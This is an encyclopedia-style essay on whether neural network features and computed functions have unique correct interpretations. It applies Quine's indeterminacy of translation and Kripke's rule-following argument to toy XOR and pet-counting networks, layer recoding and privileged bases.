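# Indeterminacy of interpretation for neural network features and computed functions

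## What it means to say that a network computes a function or represents a concept

Indeterminacy of interpretation is the possibility that a neural network has several incompatible explanations and that no fact about the network, known or unknown, makes one of them right. These explanations come mostly from mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that tries to explain a network's behavior by its internal processes. For instance, researchers in the field say that certain parts of an image classifier detect curves. Another example, from Saphra and Wiegreffe's *Mechanistic?* (2024), is that a language model continues "ABABA" with "B" because some of its components search for an earlier "A" and others pick up what came after it. Philosophers spent much of the twentieth century arguing over whether there is one right answer to similar questions about people and machines, such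 as what a foreign speaker's word means, which rule a pupil is following, or which program a physical object is running.

The AI company Anthropic writes on its *Transformer Circuits Thread* that nobody really knows how modern large language models work internally. Researchers have explained small pieces of them, but Sun and Toneva (2026) point out in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* that the field has no precise notion of a valid explanation. Two teams can therefore explain the same network differently and have no agreed way to tell whether either is wrong.

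### A network with two hidden units

A neural network uses arithmetic to turn input numbers into output numbers. It consists of units (also called neurons) arranged in layers, and each unit holds one number at a time, called its activation. To compute an activation, the network multiplies each number in the previous layer by a factor called a weight, adds the results, and usually applies a simple further step, such as replacing a negative total with zero. Training automatically adjusts the weights over many examples until the outputs are close to the desired ones. After training, the weights stay fixed, while the activations change with each input.

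A toy case has two inputs, A and B, each either 0 (off) or 1 (on), and a layer of two hidden units between the inputs and the output:

- h1 = max(0, A + B)
- h2 = max(0, A + B − 1)
- output = h1 − 2 × h2

The weights from the inputs are all 1, the −1 in the second line is that unit's bias, and the weights into the output are 1 and −2. The network has only four possible inputs, so a four-row table can describe its behavior completely.

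| A | B | h1 | h2 | h1 − h2 | output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The output is 1 when exactly one input is on. Logicians call this "exclusive or", or XOR.

Anyone interpreting the network would soon give h2 the label "A and B", since that unit is active only when both inputs are on. *Visualizing Weights* (Voss, Cammarata and colleagues, 2021) compares interpreting a network to reverse-engineering a compiled program, where the engineer has to make up variable names for values that have none.

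The other unit, h1, counts the inputs that are on, so it holds 0, 1 or 2. Subtracting h2 from h1, as in the fifth column, gives 1 whenever at least one input is on, which is "A or B". No single unit holds that value; it is a direction in the activations, meaning a weighted sum of units. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) proposed that such directions, which they called features, are the basic units of neural networks, with a single neuron being the simplest kind of direction. They called a set of features, together with the weights that connect them, a circuit. The whole toy network is one circuit, but they often studied circuits with fewer than a dozen features inside a network with vastly more.

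Olah and colleagues called their claims speculative and wrote that researchers disagreed about whether meaningful features exist. Their strongest example was a family of curve detectors in InceptionV1, an image classifier. When they generated images to maximize the activation of one of these units, the images showed curves. The photographs that activated it most also contained curves at the expected angle. As they rotated those photographs, the unit's activation gradually fell and that of the detector for the next angle rose. They also set the weights of a replacement by hand, following their account of how the detectors work, and it behaved much like the original.

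But one neuron in the same classifier responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Neurons like this are a major reason researchers now look for directions. To do this, they often use a sparse autoencoder, a small second network that rewrites the activations as a combination of a few features from a large learned dictionary.

### Function, algorithm and content

"This network does XOR" may be a claim only about the network's outputs. In that case, it describes the network's function in the mathematical sense, a pairing of inputs with outputs, regardless of how the network computes them. The last column of the truth table, which lists the outputs, is enough to check the claim.

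It may also be a claim about how the network produces its outputs. An algorithm is a step-by-step way of computing a function, and XOR has several. One algorithm, (A or B) and not (A and B), checks whether at least one input is on and whether both are, then answers yes if only the first check succeeds. Another, (A and not B) or (B and not A), checks whether A is on without B and whether B is on without A, then answers yes if either check succeeds. The two algorithms always give the same final answer, but their intermediate results can differ. When both inputs are on, both checks succeed in the first algorithm and fail in the second. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) counted 56 different formulas for XOR that use only "and", "or" and "not", with steps nested at most three deep, in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*.

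The network above fits the "A or B" version, since its output is the "or" direction minus the "and" unit. A different network fits the other:

- g1 = max(0, A − B)
- g2 = max(0, B − A)
- output = g1 + g2

In the second network, A alone activates g1, B alone activates g2, and the remaining two inputs leave both units at zero. Its outputs match the first network's for every input, so the two can be told apart only by looking inside. The first network's hidden layer has the same values for A alone as for B alone, so the step "A and not B" cannot be read from it. The second network's hidden layer has the same values when both inputs are on as when neither is, which rules out the step "A and B" there. Differences like this are a common reason for looking inside networks. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) notes that a model's success at an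 input-output task leaves open how it carries the task out.

Looking inside a network still leaves some choice about how to describe it. The first network also fits the description "count the inputs that are on, and subtract two if both are", which uses a count where the earlier description uses an "or". Both descriptions give the right numbers throughout. Deciding whether they are two algorithms or one algorithm in two notations requires some theory of what an algorithm is.

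Claims about a network can also concern content, meaning what an internal state is about. Suppose someone installs the first network in a house, so that A is on when the front door is open and B is on when the back door is. The unit h2 is then active when both doors are open, when both door sensors are sending a signal and, on most days, when there is a draught in the hall. The table and the algorithm are the same whether h2 is about doors, signals or draughts. If someone moved the network to a piano and connected it to two of the keys, h2 would presumably have nothing to do with doors, even though no weight had changed.

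Williams and colleagues observe that researchers sometimes use "feature" for a component of the network, such as a neuron or a direction, and sometimes for a property of the input, such as a curve or the Golden Gate Bridge. Philosophers distinguish the two as a representation's vehicle and its content. In this report, a feature is always the pattern in the activations, and a label is the description a researcher gives it. Whether the label states the feature's content is a separate question. Olah and colleagues reported that people had trouble even stating their views about a network because they lacked clear language to separate an object detector from "a texture detector highly correlated with an object".

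### Underdetermination and indeterminacy

When several explanations survive all the tests, the cause may be either of two different problems. The milder one is underdetermination. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* illustrates it with a shopper who spends $10 on apples at $1 each and oranges at $2 each. An observer who knows only this can rule out six oranges, but cannot tell whether the shopper bought one orange and eight apples or two oranges and six apples. The evidence underdetermines the answer, but there is an answer, and a look in the bag would reveal it. Underdetermination can also be permanent, if no possible evidence would settle the question, but even then the question may have a true answer.

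A statement is indeterminate when no fact settles whether it is true. W. V. O. Quine, the American philosopher behind much of this debate, thought that some statements about belief are indeterminate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Willard van Orman Quine* quotes his example of a person who professes to believe in the essential nobility of man, which could be a real belief or lip service. Quine held that in some people nothing in the nervous system settles which it is, so nothing they do or would do settles it either, and an observer who can't tell has not missed any fact.

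*The Underdetermination/Indeterminacy Distinction and the Analytic/Synthetic Distinction* distinguishes underdetermination from indeterminacy using two accounts that are compatible with the same possible evidence but contradict each other, so that some sentence is true on one and false on the other. The choice between them is merely underdetermined if some fact makes one account true and the other false, and indeterminate if there is no such fact. The article adds the condition that one of the two accounts is true even in the indeterminate case, and its author expects many readers to find the result absurd, but the distinction doesn't depend on this condition.

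Whether an interpretation is indeterminate then depends largely on what counts as a fact. For Quine, two accounts really differ only if they differ about the physical state of the world. By this standard, the choice between them is indeterminate if it is still open once all the physical facts are fixed. If a sealed box computes XOR, we may not know which of the two networks above is inside, but opening it would tell us, because the networks differ physically. The label on h2 is a better candidate for indeterminacy, since the arithmetic is the same whether the unit represents doors or draughts. But the physical facts also include the wiring of the house and the reasons somebody put the network there, and one of those might settle the label.

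### Why networks sharpen the question

When neuroscientists persistently disagree, it is usually reasonable to blame missing data. Voss and colleagues point out that even a complete map of the connections between a brain's neurons would omit how strong each connection is and whether it excites or inhibits. People who study artificial networks have this information. They can "easily observe every activation, every weight, and every gradient" (a gradient measures how much one number in the network would change if another did). The hard part for them is working out what the values represent.

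Researchers can also change the values inside a network, which Saphra and Wiegreffe treat as a main difference from research on the human brain. In the first toy network, with both inputs on, an experimenter can set h2 to zero while leaving h1 alone. The output rises from 0 to 2, so h2 was holding it down. But how to switch off "A and B" depends on the description. On the "or" description, the experimenter has to keep the "or" direction at 1, which means also lowering h1 from 2 to 1, and the output is then 1. On the counting description, the experimenter leaves the count at 2, and the output is 2. Each description correctly predicts the result of its own experiment, and even complete access to the network will not settle which experiment counts as switching off "A and B".

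Nobody can run a language model on every possible text or list every explanation that might fit it, so a dispute about a large model may reflect our ignorance (underdetermination) rather than indeterminacy. Méloux and colleagues avoided this problem by training networks small enough that they could list every candidate circuit. They tested for identifiability, a term borrowed from statistics, which means that exactly one explanation meets a stated set of criteria. They found that, under the criteria then in use, explanations of their networks were overwhelmingly not identifiable. This is strong evidence against the criteria, but it does not yet establish indeterminacy, because a better, well-justified criterion might rule out all but one explanation.

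### The main views

The most radical view applies Quine's argument about translation to neural networks. Quine argued that several incompatible translations of an unknown language can fit every fact about its speakers. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* stresses that he meant there is no single right translation, not just that it is hard to find. A label also translates a network's activations into English, so someone who accepts Quine's argument would expect several incompatible labels to fit every fact about the network, with no single right one.

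Rule scepticism comes from Saul Kripke's 1982 book on Ludwig Wittgenstein. Kripke asked what makes it true that a person who has always added correctly was following the rule for addition, and not some strange rule that gives the same answers for all the sums done so far. A network's weights determine its answers even to sums nobody has tried, but it is less clear whether they also determine which rule it is following, and so which of its answers are mistakes.

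Interventionists rely on experiments like the one on h2. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) describes the aim as finding mechanisms at several levels of a system instead of only recording which inputs go with which outputs. The formal version is causal abstraction, a relation in which interventions on a simple model match corresponding interventions on a detailed one. If that match holds for one algorithm and fails for the alternatives, an interventionist has grounds for saying that the network runs that algorithm.

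Matching a network to an algorithm always relies on a mapping from the network's activations to the algorithm's steps. Hilary Putnam argued in the 1980s that, given enough freedom in choosing the mapping, one can describe any ordinary object as running any program. The usual reply is to restrict the mappings. Some researchers allow only linear mappings, some prefer simple ones, and some require that a mapping also work on inputs that were not used to choose it. Each restriction needs its own defence, because adopting a rule only to get a single answer does not show that only one interpretation is correct.

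Theories of content differ on what makes an internal state represent one thing rather than another. Some philosophers say that a state is about whatever it carries information about, provided that the system uses the information. Others look for a structural resemblance between the internal states and some part of the world, or for a history of training or use that gave the state its function. These theories can assign different contents to the same unit, so the choice of theory is part of the dispute over what the unit represents.

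Pragmatists doubt that anyone needs a unique answer. Williams and colleagues hold that researchers should judge a way of dividing up a network by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention, and that different purposes may call for different divisions. This standard works well when rival explanations have the same implications for whatever researchers want to predict or control. It is harder to apply when two explanations have both proved useful but make different predictions about an untested input.

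## The Quinean view: several translations of a feature may fit all the facts

In *Word and Object* (1960), Quine imagined a linguist trying to learn an unknown language without a dictionary or an interpreter, a task he called radical translation. A rabbit runs past, a speaker says "Gavagai", and the linguist writes down "Lo, a rabbit" as a first guess. The linguist then tests the guess by asking "Gavagai?" around other rabbits and around other kinds of animals, and noting whether the speaker agrees.

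Tests like these can establish what Quine called a sentence's stimulus meaning. It consists of the set of sensory stimulations that would prompt the speaker to assent to the sentence and the set that would prompt dissent. "Gavagai" and "Lo, a rabbit" have the same stimulus meaning if the stimulations that would prompt the speaker to assent to the first would prompt the linguist to assent to the second, and likewise for dissent. Quine thought there was a fact about whether the two stimulus meanings match, and that the linguist could be wrong about it.

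But the word "gavagai" might still refer to something other than rabbits. Wherever there is a rabbit, there is also an undetached rabbit part, such as an ear that is still on the animal. "Lo, an undetached rabbit part" therefore has the same stimulus meaning as "Lo, a rabbit". Pointing doesn't help, because anyone who points at a rabbit also points at part of one. The linguist could point at the ear and then at the foot, and ask whether this gavagai is the same as that one. But to ask this, the linguist has to assume a translation of the speaker's phrase for "is the same as", as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains. A "yes" favors whole rabbits if the phrase does mean "is the same as", but the speaker should also say yes if it means "is part of the same rabbit as". Quine called this problem the inscrutability of reference.

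### Proxy functions and whole sentences

Quine used a more mechanical method in "Ontological Relativity". Reynolds, in *Proxy Functions and Inscrutability of Reference*, calls it Quine's favorite argument for inscrutability. The method uses a proxy function, which pairs every object with exactly one other object, its proxy. An object's proxy could be its "cosmic complement", the whole physical universe apart from that object. The translator then takes every name to refer to the proxy of its usual bearer, and every predicate to apply to the proxies of the things it usually applies to.

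Suppose a rabbit called Thumper is asleep. On the new interpretation, "Thumper" refers to the universe minus Thumper, and "is asleep" applies to the universe minus any sleeper. "Thumper is asleep" is still true, and on both interpretations it becomes false when Thumper wakes up. *Reassessing Referential Indeterminacy* (Nimtz 2005) explains why Quine came to prefer proxy functions. A rabbit has many parts, so rabbits and rabbit parts don't pair off one to one, and a linguist who switches between them has to adjust words like "same". A proxy function leaves the grammar, the logic and the words for counting unchanged.

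Proxy functions change what the words refer to but leave every sentence true in the same circumstances. Quine also made a stronger claim, that two translation manuals could fit everything the speakers are disposed to say and still disagree about whole sentences, so that one manual's translation is true and the other's is false. In his argument, a translator believes a standard theory of the world and knows of an odd rival theory with the same observable consequences. The translator matches all the speaker's observation sentences to English ones. Both theories contain those sentences, so the translator can attribute either theory to the speaker, and no behavior will count against the choice. Quine had no actual pair of manuals, and wrote that making a second manual would mean doing the whole job of translation again.

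The philosopher Robert Kirk objected that this argument assumes its conclusion. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, his point is that matching the observation sentences leads to indeterminacy only if those matches are the only facts about translation. If they are, and they fit more than one translation manual, then translation is already indeterminate and the rival theories add nothing to the argument.

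### What changes when the translator can see the mechanism

Quine's linguist studies speakers' behavior and never examines their brains. Quine wrote that in psychology one may or may not be a behaviorist, "but in linguistics one has no choice", since people learn a language by observing what others say and being corrected. He thought each person's neural wiring was irrelevant to what shared words mean because it is private. *Quine's Empirical Assumptions* (Chomsky, 1969) rejected this starting point. Chomsky called it pointless to set up a "complex of dispositions to respond", because such a structure has no interesting properties as far as anyone knows.

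Some AI research puts researchers in nearly the same position as Quine's linguist. *Concept Alignment* (2024) uses "gavagai" to ask whether ChatGPT understands words the way its users do, and warns that taking part in a conversation doesn't guarantee shared concepts. *Translating Neuralese* (2017) translated the lists of numbers that cooperating networks sent each other as messages, matching a message to a human phrase if both gave a listener the same beliefs about the sender's situation. This method recovered the content of the messages better than conventional machine translation did, and helped people and networks work together. But "rabbit" and "undetached rabbit part" would both lead a listener to expect the same animal in the same place, so the method can't choose between them.

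Quine's reason for ignoring the wiring does not apply to interpretability, which studies the wiring. *What Is It That You Don't Understand?* (2026) compares engineers who want to know what a machine's internal states designate with Quine's linguist, but the engineers have much more evidence. Looking inside was enough to tell the two XOR networks apart, even though their outputs matched. The indeterminacy that comes purely from behaviorism disappears once the translator can examine the internal states.

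The choice between the labels "rabbit" and "undetached rabbit part" remains. A feature might be active for every photograph of a rabbit. Each of those photographs also shows an undetached rabbit part, and the arithmetic from the pixels to the feature is the same under either label. Researchers can change the pixels or the weights and observe the effects, but they can't photograph a rabbit without also photographing some of its parts.

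Quine's physical standard for what counts as a fact also applies to networks. He wrote that the indeterminacy of translation "withstands even … the whole truth about nature". *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) similarly holds that all of a network's properties depend on low-level mathematical facts. If so, two networks with the same weights in the same surroundings can't differ in what their features are about. If a feature has only one correct label, something in the weights or the surroundings must make it correct, but this doesn't show that each feature has only one.

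### Recoding a layer

Rival interpretations of a network are easy to construct, unlike Quine's rival translation manuals, which he could only describe. Suppose a network estimates the daily cost of feeding the pets in a photograph. Its last hidden layer has two units, h1 for the number of dogs and h2 for the number of cats. The output weights are 2 and 1, so the output is 2h1 + h2, or two dollars per dog and one per cat. For three dogs and one cat, the network outputs 7 dollars.

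The same layer can also be described with two other variables:

- u = h1 + h2, the total number of pets
- v = h1 − h2, the number by which dogs outnumber cats

The output is then 1.5u + 0.5v. Substituting the definitions gives 1.5(h1 + h2) + 0.5(h1 − h2), which is 2h1 + h2 again. In the photograph with three dogs and one cat, u is 4 and v is 2, and the output is 6 + 1 = 7.

In general, let h be the list of activations in a layer, W the matrix of weights that the next layer applies to it, and A any matrix that has an inverse. If we replace h with Ah and W with WA⁻¹, the next layer receives WA⁻¹Ah, which equals Wh, so nothing after this point changes. In the example, the rows of A are (1, 1) and (1, −1), and the rows of its inverse are (0.5, 0.5) and (0.5, −0.5). Multiplying the weights (2, 1) by this inverse gives (1.5, 0.5). For a layer with a thousand units, A contains a million numbers,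 and almost any choice of them works. Nonlinear recodings allow many more choices, enough to match a network to almost any algorithm.

An engineer could use A to build a second network whose units hold u and v, by also multiplying the weights that lead into the layer by A. The two networks would behave identically, but anyone who looked inside could tell them apart. A single network with two descriptions is the harder case for interpretability. Both descriptions are true, since the dog and cat counts can be worked out from the total and the difference. They conflict when a researcher says that the network "really" represents dogs and cats, and that the total and the difference are just calculated from those counts.

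Quine's linguist has to divide the stream of speech into words before deciding whether one of them refers to rabbits or rabbit parts, and Quine thought that the speakers' behavior didn't settle where to divide it. Recoding similarly changes how the activations are divided into variables, whereas a proxy function keeps the same variables and changes their labels.

### When individual units matter

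The recoding worked because the next layer only multiplied the activations by weights and added the results. Many layers also apply a nonlinear step to each unit separately. A common one, ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero.

Suppose the pet network applies ReLU, and on some photograph its two units hold 3 and −1 before ReLU. Afterward they hold 3 and 0, so the output is 6. In a recoded network, the units would hold u = 2 and v = 4 before ReLU. ReLU doesn't change these values because both are positive, so the output is 1.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 4 = 5, which no longer matches the original network's output.

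Only a few kinds of linear recoding in a ReLU layer always leave the network's output unchanged. An engineer can reorder the units, or multiply a unit's activation by a positive number and divide its outgoing weights by the same number. Any recoding that mixes units will change the output for some activations. Researchers say that such a layer has a privileged basis, meaning that the network's operations distinguish the individual units from all other directions in the activations.

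This is a fairly good reason to describe a ReLU layer unit by unit, but not to give each unit its own label. InceptionV1 also applies ReLU, and it still has a neuron that responds to both cats and cars. In the first XOR network, "or" was a direction across two ReLU units. Someone could also keep using u and v by converting them to h1 and h2, applying ReLU and converting the results back, which gives a correct but clumsier description.

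Much of the recoding freedom remains in a transformer, the design behind most large language models. At each position in the text, the model keeps a running list of numbers called the residual stream. Each layer reads from the stream through one matrix of weights and adds its result back through another. An engineer can therefore apply A to everything that enters the stream and the inverse of A to everything that leaves it. The main restriction on A comes from normalization, which typically divides the numbers by a measure of their overall size before a layer reads them. Rotations preserve that size, so they are still allowed once the engineer has moved any separate scaling of the coordinates into the next weights. (Some models also subtract the average of the numbers, which singles out one direction.) Attention heads, which move information between positions, offer more freedom. The information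 a head carries passes only through weighted sums between the matrix that extracts it and the matrix that writes it back, so any invertible A works there.

Training can make some coordinates of the residual stream special, even though the design treats every direction alike and the finished computation would work just as well in rotated coordinates. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, found that a few coordinates held unusually large values. They thought the likely cause was Adam, a training method that adjusts the size of its steps separately for each coordinate.

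### Chomsky and ordinary underdetermination

Chomsky's best-known objection was that Quine had found only ordinary underdetermination, which leads nobody to conclude that there are no facts about tables and trees. Quine replied that once we accept a theory of nature, even one that the evidence doesn't force on us, we treat the facts about tables and trees as settled, but the choice between translation manuals is still open. *Semantic Indeterminacy and Scientific Underdetermination* reports the critics' answer that linguistics studies exactly the facts that Quine says are missing, and the Quineans' response that linguistics relies on the same doubtful notion of meaning.

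Chomsky is right about a network whose internals are hidden, since examining them would settle what is inside. But even when every weight is known, the dog-and-cat description and the total-and-difference description fit equally well if the only nonlinear steps are elsewhere in the network. This looks much more like what Quine had in mind.

A defender of Chomsky could say that interpretability has its own facts, which researchers discover as in any other science. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* compares features to subatomic particles, because researchers have to posit features to explain the network even though they have perfect formal knowledge of it. But rival theories of particles usually predict different results for some experiment, at least in principle, while the two descriptions of the pet network predict the same result for every experiment,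 as long as the experimenter specifies which numbers to change instead of using a phrase like "remove the cats". The choice between them becomes a factual question only if someone says what it means for the network to use a variable. One possible answer is that the variable must be the input to a unit-by-unit nonlinear step, but that doesn't help with a layer whose outputs only go through weighted sums.

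Other critics, including John Searle, object that Quine's argument also applies to our own words, so that none of us would know what we mean. This may be a serious problem for Quine's view of people, but the objection doesn't apply to a curve detector, since nobody thinks a curve detector has special knowledge of its own meaning.

### How terms combine, and which proxies survive

Gareth Evans argued in a 1975 article that the linguist should look at how words combine. Suppose the speakers also have a word for "white". A brown rabbit with one white foot has a white undetached part. If "gavagai" meant "undetached rabbit part", the speakers should agree to "white gavagai" when they see this rabbit, and if they refuse, the translation looks wrong. Quine's defenders, such as Christopher Hookway and Mark Richard, answer that another adjustment is always possible. The linguist could translate the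 word for "white" as "part of a white animal", although this translation becomes strange when the speakers use the same word to describe clouds.

Evans's strategy works better on networks than on people, because activations combine by fixed arithmetic. A researcher can't reinterpret ReLU as working on sums and differences of units in the way that a linguist can reinterpret the foreign word for "same". This is why u and v no longer fit the pet network once it included ReLU. The strategy can't rule out a recoding that the next layer's weights exactly undo, or a proxy function, which changes all the labels together.

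Nimtz accepts, for the sake of argument, that only behavior fixes meaning, but he points out that behavior includes more than the conditions under which sentences are true. For example, a change in the surroundings can stop people saying "It's raining" but not "Tigers are carnivores". A hiker who shouts "A tiger!" is reacting to one region of the scene. The universe minus the tiger is never in that region, so it is a bad candidate for what "tiger" refers to. The tiger's surface and its center of gravity are in that region, so they pass this test. Nimtz also rules out interpretations on which "tiger" refers to noses on some occasions and whole animals on others, and he adds a requirement about causes. He concludes that only rather exceptional proxy functions fit the facts about use.

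Researchers can run a version of Nimtz's test on an image classifier by covering up parts of a photograph. If the feature switches off when they cover the rabbit and stays on when they cover everything else, "everything except the rabbit" is a poor label. "Rabbit" and "visible surface of a rabbit" both fit these results, and the second may even be the better label, because the camera recorded only the surface. The remaining candidates are far fewer and less alarming than Quine's, but there is still more than one.

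### Indeterminacy by degrees

Bostrom (1995), in *Understanding Quine's Theses of Indeterminacy*, argues that proxy functions don't produce real rival theories. The two theories have exactly the same structure and anyone can translate one into the other, so he counts them as a single theory in different words. To show that there is no fact about reference, Quine would have to prove that a correct interpretation only needs to preserve which sentences are true, and Bostrom doesn't think he has. On the stronger claim about whole sentences, Bostrom argues that two theories with the same observable consequences may have different internal structures, and that the way speakers put their theory into words might reveal which one they hold. He suggests measuring indeterminacy by how many sentences have divergent translations, or by how far we would have to change our notion of meaning to remove the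 divergence. He thinks the indeterminacy is "at worst of a modest degree".

The pet network supports much of this. Some claims about it hold under every linear recoding. For example, some weighted sum of the layer's activations always gives the number of dogs. That sum is h1 in the original units and 0.5u + 0.5v in the new variables. Claims about single coordinates hold under fewer recodings. "The third number in the residual stream stands for dogs" can become false after a rotation that changes none of the model's outputs, while the same claim about a ReLU unit stays true under every output-preserving recoding except reordering. The claim that one set of directions is the basic one is the least secure, because the recodings keep all the directions and change only which of them count as axes.

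The AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong took up Bostrom's point about degrees and proposed an empirical test. A symbol, G, becomes active in the speaker's brain along with the word "gavagai", and an observer records when G is active and what is happening nearby. If "gavagai" means "there will be a storm tonight", G should predict storms better than it predicts rabbits, and enough observations will show whether it does. The same test works for networks. In the house with two door sensors, an observer could find out whether the unit h2 is correlated with open doors or with draughts, for example by checking it on a day when both doors are open and the air is still.

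No such record separates rabbits from undetached rabbit parts. Armstrong answers that two descriptions are synonymous if no experiment in the speaker's normal environment could distinguish them. That is reasonable for someone who only wants to predict G, but Quine would not accept it, because a rabbit and its ear are different things whether or not G can distinguish them. Armstrong also suggests checking whether the speaker has separate internal variables for "part of an animal" and "undetached", and whether they become active together with G. This would be useful evidence about how G is connected to the rest of the brain, but it requires labels for the two extra variables, and those labels have rival translations too. Armstrong concedes that situations far outside the speaker's normal environment might separate the two meanings without showing whether G had one of them all along or the speaker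 had just extended G's meaning.

### Meaning as position in activation space

Recoding also matters for an older proposal about what gives an internal state its meaning. From the 1980s onward, the philosopher Paul Churchland argued that a concept is a position in a space whose axes are the activations of neurons, and that two states are similar in meaning if they are close together in this space. In a network trained on colors, for instance, orange should lie nearer to red than to blue.

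Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore objected in *Holism* (1992) that Churchland could not compare the concepts of two people. Comparing positions requires both people to have the same axes. If the axes are the neurons themselves, two brains with different neurons never share a space. If an axis in one brain matches an axis in another because both represent, say, brightness, Churchland has relied on sameness of meaning, which is what he set out to explain. The problem arises even within the pet network, where the same photograph is at (3, 1) on one choice of axes and at (4, 2) on the other.

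Aarre Laakso and Garrison Cottrell offered a way around the problem in *Content and Cluster Analysis* (2000). They gave two networks the same inputs and, in each network, measured the distance between the activations for every pair of inputs. Then they calculated the correlation between the two lists of distances. The networks don't need shared axes or the same number of units. Laakso and Cottrell trained networks to classify colors, using different input encodings and numbers of hidden units, and found that the networks arranged their activations similarly. Churchland took the result as an answer to Fodor and Lepore.

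It is only a partial answer, because recoding can change the distances. For three photographs, one with no pets, one with three dogs and one with a single cat, the distances in the units h1 and h2 are 3, 1 and about 3.16. Switching to u and v multiplies all three distances by the square root of 2, so their correlation with the original distances is 1. Multiplying h2 by ten instead, and dividing its outgoing weight by ten, leaves the outputs unchanged but makes the distances 3, 10 and about 10.44, and the correlation falls to about −0.39. This recoding is possible even with ReLU, which permits few recodings but does allow a unit to be multiplied by a positive number.

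Sun and Toneva have more recently proved results that connect the similarity of two networks' representations with whether the networks share an interpretation. They use "interpretation" to mean an account of the underlying computation, which leaves open what the representations are about. The distances between activations leave this open too. If the activations for four colors form the corners of a square, moving every label one corner along keeps the distance between each pair of colors the same. Laakso and Cottrell could match red with red because they knew which color they had shown to each network, which the distances don't reveal.

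## The Kripkean view: the weights fix the outputs but perhaps not the rule

Recoding a layer or relabeling a feature doesn't change a network's outputs. Kripke's argument is about the outputs themselves and what could make one of them a mistake. He presented it in 1982 about a person doing addition. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein* notes that he offered it as Wittgenstein's argument "as it struck Kripke".

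### Plus and quus

Suppose a person has done many sums, but never with a number as large as 57. (Any other number would do, since everyone has some number they have never reached.) Someone asks for 68 + 57, and the person answers 125. A sceptic then suggests that by "plus" the person has always meant a different function, called quus:

- x quus y = x + y, if x and y are both less than 57
- x quus y = 5, otherwise

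Every sum the person has done so far fits both functions. If the person meant quus by "plus", the answer that agrees with their past use of the word is 5.

Kripke called this suggestion wild, but he thought that if it is false, some fact about the person must make it false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) explains that the sceptic grants the person perfect memory and knowledge of every relevant fact about their own mind and behavior. If even this person can't find the fact that makes "plus" mean addition, the sceptic concludes that there isn't one. That would be indeterminacy, not underdetermination, although some philosophers read the challenge as one about knowledge.

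Kripke set two conditions on the missing fact. It has to single out addition from all its rivals, so that 125 is the correct answer, and it has to show why the person is justified in saying 125 and isn't just guessing. The second condition is more controversial. On one reading, it requires facts about meaning to determine what people ought to say, and several philosophers deny that they do.

The person might cite a rule, such as Kripke's example of counting out x marbles in one heap and y in another, pushing the heaps together and counting the result. The sceptic can ask whether "count" meant counting or "quounting", which is the same as counting except that the answer is 5 if one of the original heaps had 57 or more marbles. A rule for counting would contain further words, and she can reinterpret those too. A mental picture of two heaps merging doesn't settle the meaning either, because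 someone could apply it in a quus-like way.

Perhaps the person's dispositions made "plus" mean addition. This looks more promising, because dispositions cover sums that nobody has asked about yet. Yesterday the person would have said 125 if asked for 68 + 57. Kripke raised three problems for this view. People's dispositions are finite, since some numbers are too long for anyone to take in within a lifetime, and a new version of quus could differ from addition only for those numbers. People are also disposed to make mistakes. Someone who always forgets to carry will answer 28 to 19 + 19, and if dispositions fix meaning, that person means some other function and has answered correctly. Lastly, meaning addition is supposed to settle what a person should say, and dispositions only determine what the person will say.

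### Kripke on machines

One possible reply is that a calculator plainly adds, and that a person's brain works like one. Kripke discussed this reply in the book, partly in a long footnote, and again in a 1984 lecture in which he spoke for himself and not for Wittgenstein. *Kripke on Functionalism* (Burgess 2016) describes the lecture from a transcript. Kripke argued against functionalism, the view that a mental state is defined by its role in a system, much as a step in a program is the same step on any hardware. His argument also applies to ordinary computers.

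A physical machine has limited memory. It can still add numbers of any length if it receives them one column at a time, because it only has to remember the carry. But Kripke explained that no such machine can multiply numbers of every length. So no physical machine multiplies, if multiplying means giving the product of any two numbers.

We could say instead that the machine runs a program that would multiply any two numbers with unlimited memory. But a program is an abstract object, and every physical machine runs its program imperfectly. Parts fail now and then, and eventually the machine stops for good. Burgess invents a function called "nultiplication", which gives the product for numbers below some limit N and zero otherwise. He sets N beyond any input that anyone will ever encounter, so no actual calculation will distinguish nultiplication from multiplication.

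The natural response is that the machine would have given the product if it hadn't malfunctioned. Kripke answers that a machine malfunctions when it fails to do what it is supposed to do, and what it is supposed to do depends on which program it is running. Burgess thinks this is the most important point in the lecture. A stuck gear is a breakdown if the program is for multiplication, but it could be a normal step in a stranger program. Jeff Buechner's *Not Even Computing Machines Can Follow Rules* (2011) describes the resulting circle. We have to set breakdowns aside to find out which function the machine computes, but we have to know the function before we can tell which events are breakdowns.

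Burgess concedes that "this machine is malfunctioning as an implementation of program T" may well state a physical fact, but the physical facts don't determine which program T is. Stabler (1987), in *Kripke on functionalism and automata*, replied that the standard account of physical computation can avoid the circle with a minor and natural addition. He described Kripke's problem as one about functions with infinitely many possible inputs. A neural network on a real computer has only finitely many, so it is a good case for examining how much of the problem remains.

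### What the weights settle

In *Moving beyond content-specific computation in artificial neural networks*, Shea describes training as giving a basic deep network a large set of input–output dispositions. These dispositions are much easier to examine than a person's. The weights, together with exact instructions for the arithmetic, fix an output for every input the network can take, including inputs nobody will ever try.

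Someone could therefore find a quus-like departure if the network had one. To compute quus on whole numbers, a network needs to detect when a number has reached 57. Two ReLU units are enough, because max(0, a − 56) − max(0, a − 57) is 0 for every whole number up to 56 and 1 for every larger one. Anyone reading the weights of a small network would see the biases −56 and −57 and wonder what they were for. A large network could spread the same computation over thousands of units, and researchers might never notice it, but they would then only be ignorant of a fact about the network.

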